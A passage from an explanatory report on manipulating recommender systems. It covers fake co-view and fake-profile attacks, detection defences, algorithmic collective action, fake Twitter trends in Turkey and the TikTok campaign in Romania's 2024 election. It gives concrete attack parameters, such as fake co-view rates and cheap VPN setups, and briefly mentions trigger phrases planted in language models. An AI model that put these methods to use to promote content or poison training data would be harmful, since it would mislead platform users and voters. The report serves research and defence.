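Here $w_j$ is the number of views of item $j$, $m_j$ is the number of fake sessions needed to get onto its list, and $M$ is the total number the attacker can create. The choice $a_j$ is 1 if the attacker targets the item and 0 otherwise. In the example, the more popular version of A needs about 65 times as many fake sessions but has 100 times as many views, so it may still be worth targeting for an attacker with enough resources.

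### A test on real websites

Yang, Gong and Cai tried this attack on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. On each site they chose 20 items to promote and 20 to demote. A site's visitors can't delete real co-views, so the researchers demoted an item by promoting the ones ranked below it until it dropped off the list. They used one server and a VPN that let them switch between more than 100 internet addresses for about $10 a month. They spent about a week estimating figures that the sites didn't publish, such as view counts, and then attacked for three weeks.

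On YouTube, their program added about 2,400 fake co-views every 12 hours and played each video for about three minutes so that the view would count. After three weeks, each promoted video appeared on the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos on average, which had more than 600,000 views in total. The attack succeeded on more than half of the lists it targeted, but the researchers avoided popular videos and chose ones with 500 to 10,000 views.

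The attack was less successful on the other sites. On Yelp, a promoted restaurant got onto the lists of just over 20 others, and on LinkedIn, a promoted profile got onto about 15 more lists than before. eBay gave much more weight to views from registered users, so the researchers had to create accounts there. On Amazon, they could attack only items with very few sales. Amazon used purchases instead of views for other items, and fake purchases cost money.

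This is unusually direct evidence, since the researchers didn't know exactly how the sites worked and the sites could have blocked them. They report no comparison with similar items they left alone, so some of the new recommendations may have arisen naturally, though probably not hundreds per video. The 600,000 views were past views of the other videos, and the researchers didn't measure how many people later saw the promoted videos on those lists or clicked on them.

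The sites may have changed a lot since then. Yang, Gong and Cai noted that YouTube had already introduced a neural-network recommender, and they didn't know whether their attack would work on it.

### Finding fake users

The most obvious defence is to remove fake users before training. Many detectors calculate statistics for each account and train a classifier to tell fake accounts from real ones. One statistic that both Fang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues used is

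$$\text{RDMA}_u = \frac{1}{|I_u|}\sum_{i \in I_u} \frac{|r_{ui} - \bar r_i|}{c_i}$$

$I_u$ is the set of items that user $u$ has rated, $\bar r_i$ is the average rating of item $i$, and $c_i$ is the number of ratings it has. The statistic is high for accounts whose ratings are far from the average on items that few people have rated, as is true of many fake users. Giving five stars to a film with an average of three adds 0.2 to the sum if the film has ten ratings, but only 0.002 if it has a thousand. An attacker can keep the total low by having the fake users rate other items close to their averages.

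Huang and colleagues tested a detector that uses several such statistics and then looks for items with many top ratings from suspicious accounts. It caught at least 94 percent of the fake users from simpler attacks. When they used their own attack on the small MovieLens set, it caught 36 of the 47 fake users. It also flagged about 13 percent of the genuine users, roughly 120 people, so the platform would have removed about three genuine users for every fake one. With the detector, the target's hit rate was 0.67 percent, less than half the rate without it but still well above the 0.25 percent before the attack.

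The detector could also miss very small attacks because it ignored items with fewer than four top ratings from suspicious accounts. If an attack used only five fake users and two of them looked normal, the detector could fail to identify the target and would then treat the other three as genuine too.

In tests by Fang and colleagues, detection worked better when there were few fake users. On Yelp, it lowered the attack's hit rate from 22.6 to 4.7 percent when 0.5 percent of users were fake, but only from 68 to 45 percent when 5 percent were. A platform may therefore need other ways to stop large groups of fake accounts.

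These tests gave the detectors an advantage, because the researchers trained and tested them on fake users from the same attack. A real platform often won't have such examples to train on. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2020) make a similar criticism in *Inference of Suspicious Co-Visitation and Co-Rating Behaviors and Abnormality Forensics*, writing that the vast majority of detection methods assume certain properties of the attack in advance.

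Statistics based on ratings don't work for clicks and views. A click has no score to compare with an average, so Huang and colleagues couldn't use their detector on the Last.fm data. For co-views, Yang, Gong and Cai suggest looking for an unpopular item that suddenly has many co-views with other items. They couldn't test this because they had no records of when the views took place. An attacker could avoid a sudden increase by spreading the fake sessions over several weeks.

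Platforms can make fake activity harder without identifying every fake account. Yang, Gong and Cai propose limiting how much each registered user can add to the co-views of any two items. If the limit were one, the attacker in the example would need 80 accounts instead of one script. They also suggest showing view counts only as ranges, so that attackers can't calculate how many sessions they need. In a simulation, ranges of 2,000 views cut an attacker's potential gain in exposure by about 40 percent. Ranges wouldn't stop an attacker who keeps adding sessions until the target appears on the list.

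Lam and Riedl recommend protecting new items by starting them off with ratings from critics or trusted volunteers. A film site could do this for a few hundred films a year, but a video platform couldn't do it for every new clip.

### Training that tolerates fake users

A platform can also train its recommender so that the fake users it fails to remove do less harm. Wang and colleagues describe training methods that give less weight to records that seem unreliable, or that use several models that correct one another. They also describe methods that draw on other information, such as an item's text and pictures, so that the recommender depends less on clicks and ratings. Fake clicks can't change a film's plot summary, but a propagandist who posts a clip also writes its title and description.

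*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) introduces an attack designed to work on recommenders that the attacker hasn't seen, and tests it against three defences on the large MovieLens dataset. One defence detects and removes fake users with principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding patterns that many users share. Another, called APT, has the platform add its own fake users to make the recommender more robust. The third, PamaCF, slightly disturbs the users' vectors during training, by an amount adjusted for each user, so that the recommender learns to tolerate small changes.

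All three defences weakened the attack, but it still did better than older attacks. The fake users from an older attack formed tight groups, while this attack's were scattered among the real users, which makes them harder to find for a detector that looks for similar accounts. APT and PamaCF don't need to find the fake users, but they leave them in the data, so the target can still benefit. Both defences may also fail if the attack changes the vectors more than the recommender was trained to handle.

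Robust training may also make recommendations worse for genuine users with rare tastes if it gives less weight to unusual behaviour. A platform would need to measure this effect alongside the hit rate of promoted items.

### Old data and assumed knowledge

Much of this research relies on a few small, old datasets. The 2026 attack used about a million MovieLens ratings, almost the same number as Lam and Riedl used in 2004. A large video platform has many thousands of times as many users as these datasets, and they mostly watch and click instead of giving stars. It also constantly adds new items and retrains its recommender on recent behaviour, so the effect of a short attack could fade as real views accumulate.

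It is also unclear how many fake users an attack would need at that scale. If they must make up 0.5 percent of all users, an attack on a platform with 100 million users would need 500,000 fake accounts. But a propagandist may only want to reach people interested in one local dispute, and the co-view example suggests that a few dozen sessions can get a video onto the recommendation list of a little-watched one. None of these experiments tested the same attack on both a small and a very large platform.

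Researchers often assume that the attacker knows more than a real one would. Some earlier attacks require all or most of the interaction data, which *Spattack* (2025) calls often unrealistic. Huang and colleagues argue that anyone can collect the public ratings on sites such as Amazon and Yelp. Their attack on the large MovieLens set also did nearly as well when the attacker knew only 30 percent of the ratings, with a hit rate of 0.92 percent instead of 0.99. Attackers who target a video platform would find it harder to collect such data, because people's viewing histories usually aren't public.

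Huang and colleagues' attack worked about as well when the target recommender had a different number of layers from the attacker's copy. But the two recommenders were otherwise of the same type and had the same training data. Attacking a platform that uses separate systems to fetch candidates and rank them would be a much harder test.

*Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) lists three requirements for a practical attack: it must work with limited knowledge of the system, transfer to unfamiliar recommenders and avoid detection. The paper argues that existing attacks meet only some of these. Most also produce only numbers, while many current recommenders use written reviews, which attackers can now generate with language models.

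The experiments may also underestimate the defences. Huang and colleagues had no access to registration details or to the links between users, which other researchers have used to detect fake accounts. Platforms also know their users' devices and internet addresses. An attack that seems undetectable from ratings alone might be obvious if 300 accounts were opened from the same place in one afternoon. But Yang, Gong and Cai got past whatever checks five large companies had in 2017 with one server and a cheap VPN.

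Nearly all of these studies measure what the recommender shows people, not what people do next. A political clip that appears in a million lists has little effect if everyone ignores it. Lam and Riedl cite an earlier experiment in which people shifted their own ratings towards false predictions that researchers had shown them. If this also happens on a real platform, genuine users could add to the false data. Lam and Riedl also searched MovieLens for real attacks, because a long-time user was convinced that people were promoting new films there, but found no evidence of any.

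## Can real users steer an algorithm by acting together?

A few hundred fans who agree to play the same song can influence a recommender much as fake users do, though each fan is a real user. Researchers call this algorithmic collective action, in which a platform's users change their own data by an agreed rule so that a model trained on it favours them or something they care about. In simulations, well under 1 percent of users can be enough. Real groups also have to recruit members, keep them to the plan and hope that the platform trains on the data they changed.

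### The theory

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, use the example of a job site for freelancers, where a model reads resumes and predicts each person's skills. A share $\alpha$ of the freelancers form a collective, and the site trains its model on the mixture

$$P = \alpha P^* + (1-\alpha)P_0$$

where $P_0$ is the distribution of ordinary data and $P^*$ is that of the data the members have changed. The members want the trained model $f$ to give a label $y^*$, such as "web developer", to any resume that contains a signal, such as an unusual dash after every 20 words. If $g(x)$ is resume $x$ with the signal added, their success is

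$$S(\alpha) = \Pr_{x\sim P_0}\left[f(g(x)) = y^*\right]$$

In the feature-label strategy, every member adds the signal and changes the label to $y^*$. In the feature-only strategy, only members who already have the label $y^*$ add the signal. This strategy suits people who can edit their resumes but not the site's labels.

For the feature-label strategy, Hardt and colleagues prove that

$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{(1-\epsilon)\Delta+\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\cdot\xi$$

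The first fraction is the number of ordinary users for each member. The uniqueness $\xi$ is an upper limit on the share of ordinary resumes that already contain the signal. The gap $\Delta$ measures how far $y^*$ trails the most likely label on such resumes, in the worst case. The last term, $\epsilon$, measures how far the model falls short of the best possible one for its training data, and is zero for a perfect model. (This is the corrected bound. The original analysis contained a mistake about imperfect models.)

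Suppose that one ordinary resume in 1,000 contains the dash, so $\xi = 0.001$. On those resumes, "web developer" is right 10 percent of the time and another label 90 percent, so $\Delta = 0.8$. If the model is perfect and 1 percent of freelancers join, then

$$S \ge 1 - 99 \times 0.8 \times 0.001 \approx 0.92$$

The model will therefore give the label to at least 92 percent of resumes with the dash. If the dash were ten times as common, the guarantee would drop to 21 percent. A rare signal needs few examples, as did the trigger phrases that Souly and colleagues planted.

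The feature-only strategy needs more people. With a perfect model, its bound simplifies to

$$S(\alpha) > 1 - \frac{1-p}{p\,\alpha}\,\xi$$

where $p$ is the lowest probability of the label $y^*$ on any ordinary resume. If $p$ is 0.1, a collective of 1 percent is guaranteed a success rate of only 10 percent, and it would take 9 percent of all freelancers to guarantee 90 percent. These are minimum figures, so a real collective could do better.

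Hardt and colleagues tested both strategies by training a small language model on 25,000 resumes. When they changed both text and labels, they could consistently control the model's output by altering fewer than 125 resumes (0.5 percent). When they changed only the text, they had to alter about 10 percent of the resumes with the target label, or 1 to 5 percent of all resumes, depending on the label. The model then included the label among a person's skills but didn't reliably rank it first. Longer training made both strategies more effective, because a better-trained model is more likely to learn a rare pattern.

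A collective can also try to erase a signal. For example, video makers who want a platform to ignore the length of their videos might leave the videos unchanged but give each one the label that is most likely when length is disregarded. To work out those labels, they need statistics about the whole population, which a single user rarely has but a large group can estimate by pooling its data.

### Fans who rearrange their playlists

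Music fans control the order of songs in their playlists. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated fans who use that control to promote a new song. They trained a public version of the model that the streaming service Deezer uses to suggest the next songs in a playlist. The training data came from a million playlists that Spotify users in the US made between 2010 and 2017. Each simulated fan controlled one playlist and inserted the song, which appeared nowhere else in the data.

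The model learns which songs tend to follow which, so the position of the new song matters. In the strategy that worked best for small groups, each fan puts the new song right after the rarest song in her playlist. Nearly half of the tracks in the data appear only once, so a single placement may outweigh all the model's other data on what follows such a track. In a second strategy, fans put the song right before the tracks that are most common in their combined playlists, so that many placements reinforce one another.

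The researchers measured amplification, the share of other people's playlists for which the model recommends the song, divided by the share of playlists the fans changed. A value of 1 means the song is recommended in proportion to the fans' numbers. The table compares placing the song after the rarest song with placing it at random. The last column multiplies the amplification for rare-song placement by the share of playlists changed.

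| Playlists changed | Amplification, random place | Amplification, after rarest song | Playlists that get the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (about 200) | 0 | 22.8 | 0.46% |
| 0.1% (about 1,000) | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| 0.2% (about 2,000) | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner report a maximum amplification of 25, which is equivalent to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song gets when it appears equally often in the training data. They give the size of the group that achieved this as 60 playlists in one place and 0.025 percent of playlists, or about 250, in another. Either group would be the size of a small fan club. The reach was also small, since 200 fans got their song recommended for fewer than one playlist in 200. With 2 percent of playlists, the second strategy had an amplification of about 10, so roughly a fifth of playlists got the recommendation.

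Fans need to know which songs are rare in the whole training set, and the platform doesn't publish this. To estimate it, the researchers used the play counts that Spotify showed on its website in 2024, which were at least seven years newer than the playlists. With these counts, a group with 1 percent of playlists still got over 85 percent of the amplification it would have had with perfect information, and a group with 0.1 percent got about half.

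Every recommendation the song gains pushes out another song, but listeners lost little. Even when the fans controlled more than 3 percent of playlists, fewer than 15 percent of the songs pushed out suited the listener. The lost recommendations were spread over songs of all levels of popularity, and no other song was affected nearly as much as the promoted one. But the simulation had only one group of fans. If thousands of fan clubs did the same, the losses could add up, and clubs might compete for the same rare songs.

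### Fans and fake users

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner contrast their method with fake-profile injection because the fans are real people who each add one song to a playlist they already have. This makes them harder to stop. A platform that looks for many accounts opened from one address will find nothing odd, and a limit on how much each account can contribute won't affect them.

Fans' real listening histories may also help, because years of playing other music have already connected them to other listeners. In simulations of coordinated bots, *CoSimRec* (2026) found that the bots' activity influenced only some recommenders on some datasets. When a recommender learned from a network of users and items, the bots' activity had to be connected to the rest of the network before it could reach other users, and even that wasn't always enough.

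When a fan puts a new song after an obscure track to promote it, the model learns from her playlist as if she liked to hear them in that order. One person with 200 playlists could get the same result as 200 fans, a risk Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn of. They add that popular artists could use the method to increase their lead over unknown ones.

Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial" because members pursue their own legitimate interests, but they acknowledge that it is technically close to data poisoning. Karan's examples of collective action in the blog post *Algorithmic Collective Action With Two Collectives* (2025) include Taylor Swift fans who promote new versions of her songs and artists who add adversarial watermarks to their work. Artists who agreed on one word to attack with Nightshade would also be acting collectively in this sense.

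### Rival groups

Most of the early theory assumes a single collective, but a popular platform may have many. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues repeated the resume experiment with two groups in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025). Each group planted a different character and wanted a different label. Each succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time when it acted alone, but when both acted at once, the success rate could fall to about 25 percent.

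The groups interfered with each other by accident. They had picked two characters that never appeared in the ordinary resumes, and the software that splits text into units for the model treated both as the same unknown symbol, so the model received one signal with two conflicting labels. When the groups used two characters that occasionally appeared in the data, they didn't conflict and sometimes helped each other. A rare signal is best for a group acting alone, but it can be risky if another group also uses one.

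Karan and colleagues also simulated groups of 10 to 50 people who gave chosen films five stars or one star on MovieLens. Two groups that promoted different films helped each other, as did two groups that demoted different films. A group that promoted films and one that demoted others interfered with each other, even though the researchers had chosen groups with very different tastes. A group's size mattered more than how similar its members were.

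Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, work out when one group in a classifier's training data prevails over the others. If we ignore sampling error and flaws in the classifier, group $c$ succeeds with a given signal when

$$\alpha_c\, p_c > \sum_{d\neq c} \alpha_d\, \Delta_{c\to d} + \alpha_0\, \Delta_{c,0}$$

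$\alpha_c$ is the group's share of the data, and $p_c$ is the share of its members' data that contains the signal. The term $\Delta_{c\to d}$ measures how strongly group $d$ links the same signal to a different label, and it is negative if $d$ wants the same label as $c$. The last term measures the same thing for people in no group.

Suppose all members of two groups use the same signal but want different labels, and 0.1 percent of ordinary data has the signal with the second group's label. If the first group has 1 percent of the data, it beats a second group with 0.8 percent, because 1 is more than 0.8 plus about 0.1. It isn't guaranteed to beat one with 0.95 percent. Groups with 1 and 0.8 percent that want the same label act like a single group with 1.8 percent. Battiloro and colleagues checked their full bounds on classifiers trained with synthetic and US Census data, and the bounds held.

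### Campaigns on real platforms

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner saw no sign in the Spotify data that fans had used strategies like theirs by 2017. But fans do organise large campaigns. For *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024), Xiao, Zheng and colleagues followed 43 organisers from 12 Chinese fan clubs for two years. The organisers decide what to do, and ordinary fans carry out tasks such as liking, reposting and playing videos. This kind of study can show how people run a campaign, but not how much attention a singer would have had without one.

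Platforms' reactions suggest that some campaigns work. The Chinese social network Weibo moved entertainment to a separate trending list in December 2020, after fans had repeatedly pushed celebrities up the main one. In 2023, the South Korean music service Melon stopped counting muted plays, which fans had used to raise their idols' rankings. Xiao and colleagues cite an estimate that this practice generated $33.2 million in revenue in 2022. In both cases, fans seem to have manipulated ranking signals, which the platforms could counter without retraining a model.

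Political activists have also tried to steer algorithms by acting together. In 2018, according to Xiao and colleagues, a large group on Reddit upvoted posts about Donald Trump until Google's ranking algorithm connected the word "idiot" with his picture.

Workers managed by algorithms also run campaigns. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Living artefact of collective action cases* describes a collection of 30 cases, which researchers gathered from forums, newspapers and academic papers. Such campaigns don't always depend on how an algorithm is trained. In the #DeclineNow campaign, which Battiloro and colleagues mention, DoorDash drivers refused low-paid orders so that the app would have to offer more.

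Platforms could also weaken collectives by changing how they train their models. Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit how much any one person's data can affect the model. Battiloro and colleagues cite research that found this can hinder collective action, so a platform that adopted it to protect users' privacy could also make it harder for them to influence the model together.

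### Recruitment, free riding and retraining

*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) suggests that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to collective action. This may be partly because the same share of users amounts to more people on a larger platform, and they can pool more data to plan their strategy. But someone has to recruit them, and many online campaigns fail. Xiao and colleagues cite a finding that over 99 percent of Change.org petitions for better privacy never succeeded.

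People also have a reason to let others do the work. Hardt and colleagues suppose that joining costs $c$, that a member gains $S(\alpha)$, and that someone who stays out still gains a share $\gamma$ of that. A person who cares only about her own gain will join if

$$S(\alpha) - c > \gamma S(\alpha), \quad \text{or} \quad S(\alpha) > \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

If $c$ is 0.3 and outsiders get half the benefit, people will join once the success rate is above 60 percent, and the group can then sustain itself. Until then, someone has to persuade people to join. If outsiders get 95 percent of the benefit, the success rate would have to be 600 percent, which is impossible, so nobody would join for the extra benefit of membership.

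A fan who wants a singer to become famous can leave the work to others, because she benefits whether or not she edits her own playlist. Freelancers have a similar problem. Once some of them have trained a model to reward resumes that contain a dash, anyone who learns of the signal can add one. Fan clubs may overcome this because members enjoy taking part and feel loyal to the group. Strangers who share a complaint about an app have fewer such reasons to take part.

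Members who do join may not follow the instructions. Karan and colleagues give the example of a group that wants to promote romantic comedies but disagrees about which films count. *Sync or Sink* (2025) treats data from members who make mistakes much like data from another group, so their mistakes can do the same kind of harm as a rival group. Some strategies are also hard to work out. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) finds conditions under which users can improve a recommender by jointly overrating certain content, even if some of them exaggerate more than others. But it offers no simple way to calculate how much each person should exaggerate.

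Even a well-organised group usually can't tell when the platform will next train its model or which data it will use. Fans of a new song might rearrange their playlists in the week of its release, but the platform might not retrain until a month later, when the song matters less to them. If they have restored their playlists by then, the new model may never learn from the changes. They also can't easily tell whether their strategy failed or the model hasn't been updated yet, so they don't know whether to try something else or wait.

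*Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) makes a related criticism of research in this field, which assumes the platform trains on the collective's data even though users may have no control over training. It proposes that users also work together to alter what they submit to a model that has already been trained. This is evasion rather than poisoning, so fans couldn't use it to get a song recommended to strangers whose playlists they don't control.

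## Have propagandists manipulated recommendation algorithms on real platforms?

Propagandists have run coordinated campaigns on many platforms, and in Turkey they were among those who got thousands of slogans into Twitter's trending topics. There is much less evidence that anyone has changed what a trained recommender learned, because outsiders can rarely see why a platform showed one post rather than another.

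Three questions help in judging a suspected case. Did people or accounts act together? Public posts are often enough to answer this. Did the platform's algorithm show the content to more people because they did? Answering this requires an estimate of how many people would have seen the content anyway. Did their activity change a trained model, or only a count used in ranking? Usually only the platform can answer this.

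### Fake trends on Twitter

*Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) examines fake trends in Turkey. The attackers faked popular support, known as astroturfing, and deleted their posts, which made the attacks ephemeral.

Twitter, now X, listed currently popular words and hashtags and updated the list every five minutes. Attackers had hundreds of accounts post the same phrase at about the same time, then deleted the posts, usually within ten minutes. Twitter's program still counted the deleted posts. People who clicked on the new trend saw none of the automated posts, and some owners of hijacked accounts never noticed.

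The researchers learned how this worked by signing up a decoy account for a free-follower scheme they suspected of hijacking accounts. Over six months, whoever ran the scheme used the decoy to post 563 times, often with phrases about to trend. The posts surrounded the phrase with random dictionary words, such as the Turkish for "to organize milk frost deposit panel". Hardly anyone else writes like this, so the posts were easy to recognise.

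Elmas and colleagues then searched an archive of 1 percent of all tweets, which also recorded deletions. They classified a trend as attacked if the archive held at least four deleted posts of this kind, equivalent to about 400 across Twitter, and if more than 45 percent of such posts had been deleted. On trends they had labelled by hand, this rule wrongly flagged no trends and missed about 1 percent of the attacks.

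"Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks: The Case of Fake Twitter Trends" identified 19,485 fake trends between June 2015 and September 2019, promoted by about 108,000 accounts. In the summer of 2019, fake trends made up 47 percent of Turkey's daily top five on average and 20 percent of the worldwide top ten. The Turkish figure reached 68 percent four days before the rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election.

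The timing is strong evidence that the attacks caused the trends. Elmas and colleagues had exact times for 1,650 attacked trends, and in 71 percent of them the attackers had deleted all their posts before the phrase reached the list. In 91 percent, posts that were deleted the same day made up at least half of all posts about the phrase up to that point. Attacked phrases typically trended about five minutes after the posts that promoted them, compared with about an hour for other phrases. They estimate that 95 percent of attacks succeeded, though they may have missed small attacks that failed.

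Reaching the trending list didn't guarantee an audience. When an advertisement for a café trended, only the automated accounts wrote about it. But when attackers promoted a hashtag meaning "Syrians get out" in September 2018, it caused a public controversy. Several academic studies later treated the hashtag as a spontaneous public outburst.

These attacks manipulated a count and didn't need to change a trained model. Twitter could have stopped them by leaving deleted posts out of the calculation. The researchers reported the problem in July 2019 and again in June 2020, but they write in a revised version of their paper that the attacks were still going on in February 2021. Twitter may already have been able to recognise some of the fake activity. It tended to display a lower number of posts beside attacked trends than beside others, even though the archive held more posts about the attacked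 trends. The researchers suggest that Twitter left automated accounts out of the displayed number. If so, it apparently still counted them when it chose the trends.

Only a minority of the fake trends were propaganda. Of the 6,566 phrases that attackers promoted in 2019, about a third were advertisements, mainly for betting sites, 19 percent were appeals to the government, such as calls to hire more teachers, and 12 percent concerned politics more directly. The same groups of accounts promoted rival parties, so the attackers were evidently selling a service, and a political client didn't need any technical skill.

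### Romania's 2024 presidential election

Călin Georgescu, a little-known ultranationalist, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.9 percent of the vote. Polls at the start of the month had put him below 1 percent. He declared no campaign spending and campaigned almost entirely online, mainly on TikTok, which has nearly 9 million users in Romania, a country of 19 million people.

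On 4 December, Romania's president released declassified intelligence about the campaign. In *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), the Romanian Intelligence Service described a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 were created in 2016 and had done almost nothing until 11 November. Organisers used channels on the messaging app Telegram to tell supporters which videos, hashtags and emoji to post.

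Two days later, the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the first round (Albert, 2024, *TikTok and the Romanian elections*). Romanian officials suspected a foreign state, and 24 Chasa's *Пращат на съд румънския бизнесмен, финансирал кампанията на Джорджеску в Tik Tok* reports that Russia denied involvement.

The fullest public description of the method is in *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025) by VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online. VIGINUM relied mostly on other people's investigations. More than 100 influencers, with over 8 million followers between them, took money to post videos that encouraged people to vote and described an ideal president without naming anyone. Coordinated accounts then filled the comments with Georgescu's name. VIGINUM believes the influencers didn't know whom they were helping.

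Other accounts posted his name under popular videos, including those of rival candidates. According to VIGINUM, this made TikTok's recommender treat him as a rising topic and show videos about him to people who had been watching other videos. The tactic resembles the fake co-views that connect an obscure item with a popular one.

### Volunteers or fake accounts?

The evidence of coordination is strong, but many of the people involved were probably real supporters. TikTok told the Romanian authorities that it had found no bot farms and that the accounts operated from many different places. The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) reports TikTok's view that they were basically "coordinated volunteers", although their growth had not been organic. TikTok also looked at 1,183 accounts that used one campaign hashtag in all their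 videos, and linked most of them to real people who had posted voluntarily.

If that is right, much of the campaign resembled the fan clubs that promote a singer's new song. But TikTok also removed fake accounts, and its figures are hard to reconcile:

| When TikTok acted or reported | What it removed |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | 22 accounts that criticised the Romanian government |
| Late November 2024 | 78 accounts, with 1,781 followers, that promoted Georgescu |
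| September to early December 2024 | 66,000 fake accounts aimed at Romanians |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 27,199 fake accounts that mainly promoted another party, AUR |

The first two figures come from EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory, the third from TikTok's testimony to the European Parliament, as reported by Euronews (2024), and the last from VIGINUM. TikTok said the 27,199 accounts had mostly posted comments and had promoted Georgescu "to a lesser extent", so that network was mostly working for somebody else. The only network that TikTok described as mainly promoting Georgescu was tiny. The 66,000 probably include ordinary spam accounts as well as political ones.

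TikTok later reported that in 2024 it had removed six covert networks aimed at Romania, according to Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok după alegerile din România*. None of these counts measures how many people saw the accounts' comments or how the recommender responded to them.

### Who paid

Investigators have learned more about the money behind Călin Georgescu's TikTok campaign than about the role of TikTok's algorithm. On 9 October 2026, prosecutors charged Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian with a background in cryptocurrency, with bribing voters. Marica reports in *Romanian prosecutors indict alleged financier of Călin Georgescu's TikTok campaign* that prosecutors allege he gave away $290,225, most of it as virtual gifts to 105 TikTok users. He remains free while awaiting trial.

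Other reports give larger sums because they count more of Peșchir's payments. TikTok confirmed that he had paid $381,000 to accounts involved in promoting Georgescu in the month before the vote. Adevărul's *„Vreau să câștige țara”* cites a total of $957,842 paid to 265 people between March 2024 and January 2025, which prosecutors only partly connect with the promotion of Georgescu. Peșchir admits sending gifts and supporting Georgescu but denies asking anyone to vote for Georgescu in return.

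His messages suggest that he wanted to influence what TikTok recommended. He told one contact that algorithms "form organically" when everybody posts about a candidate, and another that he had spent the day liking and commenting on whatever he could find about Georgescu. The messages don't establish whether this worked, and the trial may not either, since prosecutors can prove bribery without showing that the recommender did anything unusual.

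Peșchir wasn't the only source of money, and some of it may have been meant for a different candidate. Buciu (2026), in *Stenograme*, reports that somebody diverted a campaign for Nicolae Ciucă, one of Georgescu's rivals, and adapted it to support Georgescu. Romanian intelligence reported that a supposedly South African agency had offered influencers €1,000 for a video. VIGINUM found technical links between this agency, a marketing firm for online casinos and a Ukrainian advertising agency. It is still unclear who ordered the coordinated comments.

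### Did TikTok's algorithm decide the result?

Georgescu's audience grew very quickly. VIGINUM cites a count of 73.2 million views in seven days for videos with his name as a hashtag, and his followers tripled in the two weeks before the vote. The influencer campaign's hashtags reached ninth in TikTok's worldwide trends, according to Romania's interior ministry. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), a paper on researchers' access to platform data, says the activity made TikTok suggest him in searches. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) puts his total TikTok views at 1.4 billion and partly credits a network of Telegram channels.

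A view count doesn't show whether the viewers were real people or fake accounts, or whether TikTok recommended the videos or people looked for them. If each of the 25,000 accounts had played 100 videos with Georgescu's hashtag every day, they would have added 17.5 million views in a week, almost a quarter of the 73.2 million. Nobody has shown that they did this, but the total alone doesn't rule it out.

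Georgescu might have reached many more people than his rivals even if every supporter had acted alone. Romanian intelligence says that TikTok restricted other candidates' posts because they were marked as political, while it treated his unmarked posts as entertainment and showed them widely. Romania's election authority ordered the removal of his unmarked campaign material four days before the vote. TikTok said it had blocked the posts in Romania, but the intelligence service found that people there could still see some of them on election day.

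Many viewers may also have liked his videos. Recommenders promote what people watch, so a genuine rise in interest and a coordinated push can be hard for outsiders to tell apart. TikTok could compare the accounts' behaviour, and it concluded that the growth was unlike that of ordinary viral content. But it has not published an estimate of how many views the coordination added.

The court didn't settle this question. It annulled the result because irregularities had made the contest unequal, and it didn't have to find that they had changed the outcome. VSquare, a network of investigative journalists, points out that neither the court's decision nor the intelligence reports explain how the operation affected TikTok's algorithm or the voting.

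*Zero evidence* (2025), an opinion piece in Brussels Signal, goes further and argues that the intelligence notes contain few concrete facts and no evidence of Russian funding. It also ridicules the 797 old accounts because they would be older than TikTok. This objection is weak, because TikTok took over the accounts of an earlier app, Musical.ly, in 2018. But the piece is right that the notes don't connect the money to Russia. Organising supporters on Telegram is also common in political campaigns.

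Coordination probably increased Georgescu's reach on TikTok, but the public evidence can't show by how much, and it is even weaker on whether this won him the first round. VIGINUM has no doubt that people manipulated the recommender, but accepts that visibility alone can't explain a vote. The final polls put him at 10.6 percent, so he either gained a lot of support in the last few days or already had supporters the polls had missed.

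It is also unclear whether the campaign changed a trained model or only inflated counts, so outsiders can't tell whether TikTok undid the effect by removing the fake accounts.

### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules for large platforms, can better find out because it can demand TikTok's internal documents. It opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation would focus on TikTok's recommender systems and political advertising policies and had no deadline. The Commission is investigating whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced the risks to elections, including the risk that coordinated or automated accounts would exploit the recommender.

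Almost two years later, the case is still open. A Commission spokesman called TikTok "extremely cooperative" in February 2026, according to Reuters' *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU’s probe on Romania election, Commission spokesperson says* (2026). In October, he said the Commission was still requesting information and now also using evidence from other European elections, as Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România* reports. The Commission could fine TikTok up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover if it finds a breach.

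Other cases against TikTok have moved faster. *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) announced preliminary findings in July 2026 about the safety of children's accounts. *UE acuză TikTok că încalcă regulile europene cu efectul „vizuină de iepure”* (Sîrbu, 2026) reports that on 6 November the Commission accused the company of breaking EU rules through the "rabbit hole" effect. Neither is a finding about the Romanian election.

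Suspicious accounts appeared again when Romania repeated the election in May 2025. Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* counted 323 TikTok accounts that impersonated candidates or parties over five weeks of monitoring. This count isn't comparable to the much larger ones from 2024, because the monitors looked only for impersonators, not for volunteers or accounts that only comment.

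### Tests with purchased engagement

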